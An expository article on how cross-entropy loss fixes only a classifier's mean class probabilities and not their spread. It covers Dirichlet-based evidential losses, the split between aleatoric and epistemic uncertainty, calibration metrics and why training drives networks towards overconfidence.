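# Cross-entropy loss and predictive uncertainty: what the loss leaves out and what uncertainty-aware losses change

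## Class probabilities, cross-entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most neural-network classifiers output a probability for every class, usually learned by minimising cross-entropy loss, which is small when the correct class receives a high probability. Predictive uncertainty is the doubt that remains about the answer after the model makes its prediction. The class probabilities are the usual way to express it, with a highest probability of 0.99 indicating little doubt and one of 0.34 indicating a lot.

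Class probabilities don't show how well the training data support them. Suppose two classifiers sort wildlife photographs into foxes, dogs and wolves. One learned from 97 photographs much like the one it must now classify, the other from only seven. Both assign 0.8 to fox and 0.1 each to dog and wolf, but anyone deciding whether to act on a prediction or consult a zoologist has good reason to treat the two predictions differently. The first classifier's 0.8 is close to a measured frequency, while the second's is not much better than a guess, and the true figure could easily be 0.6 or 0.95. Since 2018, researchers have proposed training losses meant to make a network express this uncertainty too, by predicting a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single vector.

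### How a classifier produces and learns its probabilities

The last layer of a network with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. Logits can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of (2.08, 0, 0) have exponentials of about 8, 1 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Logits of (4.38, 2.30, 2.30) have exponentials of about 80, 10 and 10, which give the same probabilities. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, and dividing by their sum cancels it.

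Cross-entropy compares these probabilities with the correct label. Write the label as a vector $y$ with a one for the correct class $c$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$L_{\text{CE}}(p, y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k = -\log p_c$$

with natural logarithms. If the photograph does show a fox, the prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) costs $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$. If it shows a wolf, the cost is $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$. Training searches for network weights that make the average cost over the labelled examples as small as possible. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, point out that this is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. As such it yields one estimate of the class probabilities and no variance around it.

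The main alternative is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared distance between the probabilities and the label:

$$L_{\text{Brier}}(p, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

The same prediction scores 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 if the animal is a fox and 1.46 if it is a wolf. Some texts, including Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divide the sum by the number of classes, which changes the scale but not the ranking of predictions.

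Both losses are strictly proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. In terms of a loss, let $q$ be the true class probabilities. The expected loss $\sum_k q_k L(p, k)$, where $L(p, k)$ is the loss when class $k$ turns out to be correct, must then be smallest at $p = q$ and nowhere else. For cross-entropy, reporting $p$ instead of $q$ adds

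$$\sum_{k} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

to the expected loss. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it is zero only when the two agree. For the Brier score the extra cost is the squared distance between $p$ and $q$. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Reporting them costs 0.639 in expected cross-entropy. The bolder report (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) costs 0.683, and the more timid (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) costs 0.665. Accuracy has no such property, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, because it depends only on which class comes first: (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) earn the same accuracy whatever the truth is.

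Strict propriety determines where the minimum lies when the loss is averaged over the true distribution of outcomes. It does not ensure that a particular network comes close to that minimum with the examples it was trained on, and the two fox classifiers differ in how close they come.

### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Predictive uncertainty is usually divided into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even when the true probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might answer fifty-fifty to both questions. They could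 look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

They also borrow an example from Kull and Flach that is closer to the fox photographs. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50% on one day, but unsure of her best estimate of 20% for another day because she has too little data. Judged by the probabilities alone, the 20% forecast looks more confident.

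Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) formalize this distinction. Each input $x$ has a true conditional distribution over labels. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if the learner knew this distribution exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the distribution itself, which the learner can only estimate. A single vector of class probabilities can represent aleatoric uncertainty, but representing epistemic uncertainty requires a distribution over such vectors or a set of them.

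Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on how the inputs are described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when each input is described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. With only the first feature, the overlap looks like irreducible randomness. Similarly, a blurred photograph may not show whether an animal is a dog or a wolf, but one from a better camera would.

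The distinction matters when a system can decline to answer or someone can collect more data before deciding, because the best next step then depends on the source of the uncertainty. More labelled fox photographs will help the classifier that learned from seven, but they won't help with an image that is ambiguous in itself. Bayesians often argue that a decision-maker who must choose now and cannot learn more needs only the overall probability of each outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree for these forced choices, but reply that many choices are not forced.

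### The Dirichlet distribution

A distribution over class probabilities is a probability distribution whose every draw is itself a vector of class probabilities. One draw might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the next (0.85, 0.05, 0.1). The standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class and a density proportional to

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

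over all vectors $p$ of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Its behaviour depends on the total concentration $S$, the sum of the parameters. The mean and variance of each class probability are

$$m_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \text{Var}(p_k) = \frac{m_k(1 - m_k)}{S + 1}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

The relative sizes of the parameters determine the mean, which serves as the model's ordinary prediction. For a given mean, the sum of the parameters determines the spread. Multiplying every parameter by ten leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance by nearly a factor of ten.

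The parameters can be read as counts. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) shows that Bayesian updating of a Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha_k$ on $N_k$ observed labels of each class gives another Dirichlet, with parameters $\alpha_k + N_k$. A sensible starting point is Dir(1, 1, 1), under which every vector of class probabilities is equally likely. Let fox be class 1 and the correct answer. If the seven photographs behind the second fox classifier all showed foxes, the result is Dir(8, 1, 1). If the 97 photographs behind the first showed 79 foxes, 9 dogs and 9 wolves, the result is Dir(80, 10, 10).

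| | Dir(8, 1, 1) | Dir(80, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| Total concentration $S$ | 10 | 100 |
| Vacuity $K/S$ | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation of $p_1$ | 0.12 | 0.04 |

About 7% of draws from Dir(8, 1, 1) put the probability of fox below 0.6, compared with fewer than 0.01% of draws from Dir(80, 10, 10). Cross-entropy on the mean is 0.22 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

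Vacuity, in the third row, measures missing evidence. Sensoy and colleagues have the network output a non-negative number $e_k$ for each class, which they call evidence, and set $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. Vacuity is then $K/S$. With no evidence, every $\alpha_k$ is one, $S$ equals $K$, and vacuity is one. In their example with ten classes, evidence of 40 for one class and none for the others gives $S = 50$, a vacuity of 0.2 and a mean probability of 0.82 for that class. Adding one to the evidence keeps vacuity from exceeding one. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) observe in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* that this bound disappears if the network's outputs are used directly as the Dirichlet parameters.

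In the Bayesian calculation, the parameters are counts of observations, but a neural network's "evidence" is an output like any other, and it behaves like a count only if training makes it do so.

Entropy gives a second way to describe the same two distributions. The entropy of a probability vector, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Both distributions have the mean prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), whose entropy is 0.639. Ulmer and colleagues give formulas that split this entropy into two parts. One is the average entropy of the individual draws, which represents the randomness in the outcome. The rest, called mutual information, grows with the disagreement among the draws. The two parts are 0.555 and 0.084 for Dir(8, 1, 1), and 0.629 and 0.010 for Dir(80, 10, 10).

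The entropy of the mean alone is a poor measure of missing evidence. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares Dir(1, 1, 1), which represents no evidence, with a Dirichlet whose parameters are equal and very large, which represents plenty of conflicting evidence. Both have a mean of one third for every class, so the entropy of the mean is as high as possible in both cases, but vacuity is 1 in the first and close to 0 in the second.

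In their survey, Ulmer and colleagues illustrate how this could look in a trained network with the Iris data, petal measurements from three species of flower. They trained a network that outputs Dirichlet parameters and an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the Dirichlet network placed its density between those two species. For a point far from all the training data, its density was almost flat, while the ensemble members still favoured two of the three species. This is a toy problem with three test points chosen for illustration. Ulmer and colleagues also warn that the Dirichlet network's behaviour here is an ideal, and that ordinary loss minimisation does not encourage it.

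### Measuring whether the uncertainty is any use

Nobody observes the true class probabilities of a photograph, so researchers test uncertainty estimates indirectly, by comparing them with the model's right and wrong answers over a whole data set.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions made with that confidence are correct. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates it with the inputs to which a model assigns probability 0.3 for some class: if the model is well calibrated, 30% of them belong to that class. In practice most studies check only the top-ranked class, whose probability is the model's confidence. The usual summary number, and the main one in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, take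 the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number $n_b$ of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \right|$$

Suppose a model makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 40 are correct, and 50 at confidence 0.6, of which 30 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, which average to an ECE of 0.05. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. ECE also uses only the mean prediction, so it can't distinguish Dir(8, 1, 1) from Dir(80, 10, 10), which have the same mean.

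Selective prediction tests whether a system is more uncertain when it is wrong. The system withholds its answer when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and researchers report coverage, the share of inputs it still answers, alongside accuracy on those inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 85 of 100 inputs right, and 12 of its 20 most uncertain answers are wrong. Withholding those 20 lowers coverage to 80% and raises accuracy on the remaining 80 to 96% (77 of 80). If uncertainty were unrelated to correctness, withholding answers would lower coverage but leave accuracy roughly unchanged. Hayta and colleagues use selective prediction to evaluate a recogniser of spoken command words.

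The third measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input that should look uncertain has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen input that should not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The inputs that should look uncertain may be the ones the model got wrong, or out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind not found in the training data. For example, if two out-of-distribution inputs have vacuity 0.20 and 0.90 and three in-distribution inputs have 0.03, 0.05 and 0.30, the out-of-distribution input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

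Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The entropy of the predictions separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but some items of clothing received very low entropy and some misshapen digits received high entropy. Clothing is also an easy test, since it looks nothing like a digit. Unfamiliar inputs that lie close to the training data are much harder to detect.

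## Why cross-entropy depends only on the mean prediction

When the photograph shows a fox, cross-entropy on the mean is 0.22 for both Dir(8, 1, 1) and Dir(80, 10, 10), although the second has ten times the total concentration. The loss is the same for any two distributions over class probabilities with the same mean, because the probability of a single label is its mean probability and cross-entropy depends only on that probability.

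### The probability of a label is an average

We generate a label from a distribution over class probabilities by drawing a vector $p$ from the distribution, then drawing a label using the probabilities in $p$. Suppose the distribution contains only two vectors, equally likely, which put the probability of fox at 0.9 and 0.7. The label is then fox with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. This probability is also 0.8 if the distribution has all its weight on 0.8, or if 80% of draws give fox a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0.

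A Dirichlet has infinitely many vectors to average over, so the average is an integral:

$$P(y = c) = \int p_c \, \text{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) \, dp = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\Gamma(S+1)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_c + 1)}{\Gamma(\alpha_c)} = \frac{\alpha_c}{S}$$

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) work through the steps in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Multiplying the density by $p_c$ raises the exponent of $p_c$ by one, which gives, up to a constant, another Dirichlet density with $\alpha_c + 1$ in place of $\alpha_c$. The integral is therefore a ratio of normalising constants, which involve the gamma function $\Gamma$, an extension of the factorial. Since $\Gamma(t+1) = t\,\Gamma(t)$, almost all the factors cancel.

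Taking minus the logarithm gives the loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{\alpha_c}{S} = \log S - \log \alpha_c$$

Sensoy and colleagues (2018) derive this formula as Type II maximum likelihood. This method averages over the class probabilities and then fits the parameters of the distribution they came from, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood fits the probabilities themselves. Hayta and colleagues call the same formula a plug-in loss because it plugs the Dirichlet mean into ordinary cross-entropy. For the two fox distributions it gives log 10 − log 8 and log 100 − log 80, both 0.223. Dir(8000, 1000, 1000) would also score 0.223.

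This result depends on averaging the draws before taking the logarithm. Taking the logarithm of each draw and then averaging gives the expected cross-entropy, a different loss that also depends on the spread of the draws.

If many Dirichlets achieve the same loss, training has no unique solution. Jürgens and colleagues prove this and show it in an experiment with two classes and one input feature, where the true probability of one class varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained the same small network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, for up to 15,000 passes through the data, changing only the random starting weights. The network output the two parameters of a two-class Dirichlet. The average values of these parameters differed widely between runs, and adding a regulariser that favours spread-out distributions substantially reduced the variation.

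The convention $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, which Sensoy and colleagues use, narrows the choice of $S$ a little. No parameter can fall below one, so $S$ must be at least one divided by the smallest mean probability, but it has no upper limit. Dir(8, 1, 1) is the least concentrated distribution with mean (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) that this convention allows, and a mean of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) requires $S$ of at least 100. A confident prediction therefore requires a large total concentration, even if the model learned from only seven photographs.

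### The same freedom inside a softmax network

An ordinary classifier's output can be read as a Dirichlet distribution. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) set $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$. The Dirichlet mean $\alpha_k / S$ is then the softmax formula. On this reading, every softmax classifier outputs a distribution over class probabilities but uses only its mean. Hayta and colleagues state this correspondence as a theorem that holds whatever loss was used to train the network.

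The logits (2.08, 0, 0) correspond to Dir(8, 1, 1), and (4.38, 2.30, 2.30) to Dir(80, 10, 10). Adding a constant $a$ to every logit multiplies the total concentration $S$ by $e^a$ but leaves the softmax output unchanged. Malinin and Gales therefore call the total concentration "degenerate under standard cross-entropy training". *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out that the constant can differ for every input. A network could therefore have any pattern of total concentrations across inputs, such as high for familiar photographs or high for unfamiliar ones, with the same cross-entropy.

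The slope of the loss shows what training does with this freedom. For each logit,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

The probabilities and the label entries each sum to one, so these slopes sum to zero, as *The Z-loss* (2016) notes. For a fox with prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the slopes are (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). If gradient descent could adjust the logits directly with a step size of one, it would raise the fox logit by 0.2 and lower the other two by 0.1 each, leaving the sum of all three unchanged.

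The total concentration $S$ would still change, because it is a sum of exponentials. This step takes $S$ from 10 to about 11.6 if we start from Dir(8, 1, 1), and from 100 to about 116 if we start from Dir(80, 10, 10). The mean prediction for fox rises to 0.84 in both cases, and the tenfold gap in $S$ remains after this step and every later one. Training changes the total only as a by-product of changing the mean. The curvature of the loss doesn't constrain the total either. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows, for a mixture of two models' logits, that the curvature is zero along a shift common to all the logits.

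Training a real network adjusts weights that are shared between inputs, so the sum of the logits for a given photograph can drift as the network's internal features change. But the loss doesn't make that drift depend on the amount of data. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and Jürgens and colleagues note that subtracting the same vector from all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Statisticians usually remove this redundancy from the equivalent regression model by dropping one of the vectors, but Jürgens and colleagues point out that doing the same here would fix the epistemic uncertainty at a predefined level.

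Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, also removes the redundancy. Under plain gradient descent, it shrinks the sum of the class weight vectors towards zero. If the bias terms start at zero, the logits for each input then sum to about zero too. The total concentration $S$ then equals one divided by the geometric mean of the class probabilities, which is 5 for (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and about 22 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). This gives $S$ a definite value, but one that can be calculated from the mean prediction, so it adds no further information.

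This free constant also comes up in distillation and model compression. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) trains one network to imitate the range of logits produced by several separately trained networks. Those networks can have very different logits but the same softmax probabilities, so the method first subtracts a normalising constant from each network's logits. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) removes the shared component when compressing a model's output layer, which leaves the predictions unchanged. If the model applies a nonlinear function to its logits before the softmax, that function can make a common shift unequal, so the method restores the shared component before applying it.

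### One label per photograph

Training the same softmax network differently wouldn't recover the spread around the mean prediction, because the labels don't contain it. For example, one coin might be known to be fair, while nothing is known about another, so every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The unknown coin's average bias is one half, so the probability of heads on a single toss is one half for both coins.

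Collecting more coins doesn't help if each is tossed only once. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses a more extreme version of the unknown coin, which always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal chances. If one bag holds 1,000 fair coins and another holds 1,000 of the extreme coins, tossing every coin once gives about 500 heads from either bag. Any particular sequence of results has the same probability for both, so no statistical method could tell the bags apart. Most image data sets are like this because each photograph has its own class probabilities and only one label.

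Cross-entropy adds up a separate loss for each photograph, as if each had its own draw of class probabilities. Similar photographs still help the network estimate the mean. Suppose the network outputs the same distribution for all 97 photographs used to train the first fox classifier, of which 79 show foxes, 9 dogs and 9 wolves. The total loss is 79 × 0.223 + 18 × 2.303, or about 59.1, whether that distribution is Dir(8, 1, 1) or Dir(80, 10, 10), because both have the same mean. Scoring several labels jointly, as repeated observations of one unknown vector of class probabilities, would distinguish the two. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, note that cross-entropy extends easily to joint predictions, although people typically use it on single labels.

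The missing information can greatly affect decisions. Osband and colleagues describe someone who chooses a coin for each toss and wants as many heads as possible over time. With ten tosses, always choosing the fair coin gives five heads on average. Trying the extreme coin first, keeping it if it lands heads and switching to the fair coin otherwise, gives 7.25. The single-toss probabilities are the same for both coins, so they aren't enough to find this strategy. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that predictions can be optimal under single-label log loss and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

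Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the problem as a mismatch of levels. The model predicts a distribution over vectors of class probabilities, each of which is itself a distribution over labels, but training compares this prediction directly with a label. Judging the spread of the prediction properly would require a sample of probability vectors for the same input. They argue that no such data can exist even in principle, because the true vector for a given input is constant.

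### What cross-entropy does capture

The mean prediction is still useful. Because cross-entropy is strictly proper, a network that reached the population minimum, the lowest average loss over the whole data distribution, would predict the true class probabilities. The remaining loss would be the entropy of those probabilities, which measures the aleatoric uncertainty. If 60% of blurred photographs of a certain kind show dogs and 40% show wolves, this entropy is 0.673.

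With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, and a single vector of class probabilities would be enough. The spread of a distribution over such vectors, which expresses that uncertainty, matters because training sets are finite.

### The cost of different mistakes

Besides spread, cross-entropy ignores how a prediction divides probability among the wrong classes. If the correct class is fox, the predictions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) have the same loss, because only the probability of fox enters the formula. Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues objected in *Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers* (2021) that the loss "completely ignores" this division, and that training therefore takes no account of which mistakes are dangerous.

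For a single label, cross-entropy depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct class, but averaged over a data set it depends on the probability of every class. If 20% of similar photographs show wolves, those photographs are labelled wolf, and a network that gives wolf too little probability has a higher loss on each of them. The loss still ignores the consequences of different mistakes. If the probability of wolf is the same, the loss is the same whether the network mistakes the wolf for a dog or for a fox.

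One remedy is to train with the same loss and account for the consequences of errors when choosing an answer. Suppose treating a wolf as a dog carries a penalty of 10 and treating a dog as a wolf carries a penalty of 1. With a prediction of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for wolf, the expected penalty is 4 for answering "dog" and 0.6 for answering "wolf", so "wolf" is the better answer even though it is less likely. This works well if the probabilities are good. If they aren't, it may help to include the penalties in training.

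Sensoy and Saleki's group tested the second approach on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images of animals and vehicles. They invented a table of costs for each. For the digits, reading a 2 as a 7 costs 25, while reading a 7 as a 2 costs 5. For CIFAR-10, confusing two animals costs 1, but classifying a vehicle as an animal costs 50. They compared four ways of training the same small network:

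| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.16 | 8.42 | 5.8 |
| Cross-entropy adjusted for costs | 5.9 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Evidential deep learning | 11.0 | 10.04 | 6.1 |
| Evidential deep learning with costs | 3.44 | 3.48 | 3.54 |

The figures are misclassification costs, so lower is better. Plain evidential deep learning, which outputs a Dirichlet and uses expected cross-entropy with a KL regulariser, did about as well as cross-entropy on MNIST and worse on the other two. Modelling the spread doesn't make a classifier avoid high-cost errors. The version with costs did much better because it penalises evidence for high-cost wrong classes and shifts the starting values of the Dirichlet parameters towards lower-cost classes. But the comparison doesn't include a cross-entropy network that picks the answer with the lowest expected cost after training,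 as in the wolf example, so it doesn't show that the training loss had to change.

### Whether maximum likelihood is the cause

Sensoy and colleagues (2018) blamed the missing spread on maximum likelihood itself, writing that, as a frequentist technique, it "is not capable of inferring the predictive distribution variance". *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Tsiligkaridis, 2019) and *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) make the same claim. It describes a softmax classifier well enough, but maximum likelihood is not the reason the spread is missing.

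A network trained with cross-entropy estimates the variance of the label whenever it estimates the class probabilities. For example, whether the label is fox is a yes-or-no outcome, so if its probability is 0.8, its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The network cannot infer the variance of the class probabilities themselves, because of the kind of data it is trained on.

Counts, such as the number of foxes that a camera records in a night, contain information about how much the underlying rate varies. If foxes arrive independently at a fixed average rate of four a night, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, 4. If the rate itself changes from night to night, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, the variance of the counts rises to 8. Maximum likelihood can therefore estimate the spread of the rates from one count per night. It can't do the same with one yes-or-no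 label per night, because the variance of such a label is $m(1-m)$ for mean $m$, however widely the underlying probability varies.

Jürgens and colleagues prove the general version of this contrast. When the unknown rate follows a gamma distribution, the usual choice for counts, every setting of its parameters predicts a different distribution of counts, whereas many settings of a Dirichlet predict the same probabilities for a single label. They caution that the gamma's estimated spread is the one that best fits the data and is not guaranteed to match the uncertainty due to a limited training set.

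Frequentist statistics also measures that uncertainty, by how much the estimate would change with a different training set. In their two-class experiment, Jürgens and colleagues generated 100 training sets, fitted an ordinary network to each with the standard log loss, and used the spread of the 100 predictions as the reference that evidential methods should match. They could generate new training sets because their data source was synthetic. Someone with only one data set has to approximate this, for example by resampling its examples.

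For the 97 photographs, of which 79 show foxes, the estimated probability is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.04, close to the standard deviation of Dir(80, 10, 10). But the approximation can fail when data are scarce. For the seven photographs that all show foxes, the estimate is 1 and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Resampling the seven also gives zero, since every resample contains only foxes. An exact 95% confidence interval is more sensible and runs from 0.59 to 1. So a frequentist can express the uncertainty, but only with a calculation beyond minimising the loss.

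Giving the network a Dirichlet output does not solve the problem by itself either, because the Type II loss is still maximum likelihood on single labels and leaves $S$ as undetermined as the softmax does. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that learning a distribution over class probabilities requires a prior (a distribution chosen before seeing the data), and that the choice of prior affects the model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

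## How training with cross-entropy leads to overconfidence

A classifier's mean prediction can also be too extreme. If 80% of photographs of a certain kind show foxes and a network predicts (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) for them, the network is overconfident because its confidence exceeds its accuracy. This problem is separate from the missing spread. A softmax network that predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for these photographs has the right mean but gives no spread. A network that outputs Dir(8, 1, 1) gives a spread, but its mean of 0.8 for foxes is too high if only 60% of the photographs show foxes.

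Cross-entropy does not depend on the spread, but it is strictly proper, so it penalises a mean that is too extreme when the loss is averaged over the true probabilities. Overconfidence arises because training instead averages the loss over a finite set of labels.

### Why larger logits keep lowering the training loss

With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin $m$, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other:

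$$p_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}, \qquad L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

Raising the margin from 5 to 10 raises the confidence from 99.3% to 99.995% and lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045. Doubling every logit doubles every margin without changing any predicted class. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits therefore always lowers its training loss.

Mistakes on the training set limit how large the logits grow. If one example has a margin of −5, doubling the logits raises its loss from about 5 to about 10, which cancels the total reduction in loss on roughly 750 examples whose margins go from 5 to 10. This limit disappears when a network is flexible enough to classify every training example correctly.

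This is consistent with cross-entropy being strictly proper. A strictly proper loss is smallest when the predictions match the label frequencies in the data it averages over, and each training photograph has only one label, which therefore has a frequency of 100% for that photograph. In the earlier example, 79 of the 97 photographs show foxes. A network that can't tell the photographs apart does best by predicting about 0.81 for fox every time, for a total loss of about 47 (using natural logarithms). A network that can tell them apart can assign nearly 1 to each photograph's own label and bring the total close to zero. It will then be just as confident about new photographs, whose labels it hasn't seen.

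*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies logistic regression, a one-layer classifier trained with cross-entropy, on data that a flat boundary divides without error. At any finite weights, a step in the direction of weights that separate the classes lowers the loss on every example, so the slope of the loss is never zero and no finite weights minimise it. Gradient descent therefore enlarges the weights, and with them the logits, without limit.

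The growth is slow. For an example with a large margin the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and so is its slope. A margin that grows at the rate $e^{-m}$ grows like the logarithm of time. Soudry and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ defines the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set. The training loss falls as $1/t$, but the direction of the weights approaches that of $\hat{w}$ only at a rate of $1/\log t$. Accuracy on new examples can therefore keep improving long after the training loss is negligible.

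New examples on the wrong side of the boundary have negative margins, and these grow in size too. Their loss rises with $\log t$, so the average loss on held-out data can go up while the error rate goes down. Soudry and colleagues saw this when they trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on the weights:

| Passes through the training data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
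|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights (norm) | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

They conclude that practitioners should use the validation error to decide when to stop training, since the rising validation loss only reflects larger weights. That is good advice for someone who needs only the top-ranked class, but the network's probabilities are worse after 4,000 passes than after 50.

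The proof covers linear models and, under extra conditions, a single layer of a deep network. It assumes small step sizes, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the linear result to large constant step sizes. Weight decay stops the growth of the weights, because its penalty increases with their size while the possible further reduction in loss shrinks towards zero.

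Larger networks of the time showed the same pattern. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The deep network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the shallow one. Late in the training of a similar 110-layer network, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

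Guo and colleagues also varied the networks one factor at a time. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and less weight decay. Adding weight decay kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They say they cannot claim causality, but these results fit the logit-growth explanation.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are also overconfident about inputs unlike anything in the training set, which has more to do with their architecture than with the loss. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

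Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-rising logit and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. For example, a gap of 5 becomes about 10 when $\alpha$ doubles.

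Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network makes high-confidence predictions far from the data in almost every direction. The proof assumes nothing about the loss and requires only that no two classes have logits that change at identical rates in any region, a condition they consider very weak.

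The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so Hein and colleagues also ran experiments. They multiplied each image in a set of random noise images by the smallest factor that made a network 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the four networks they tested were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

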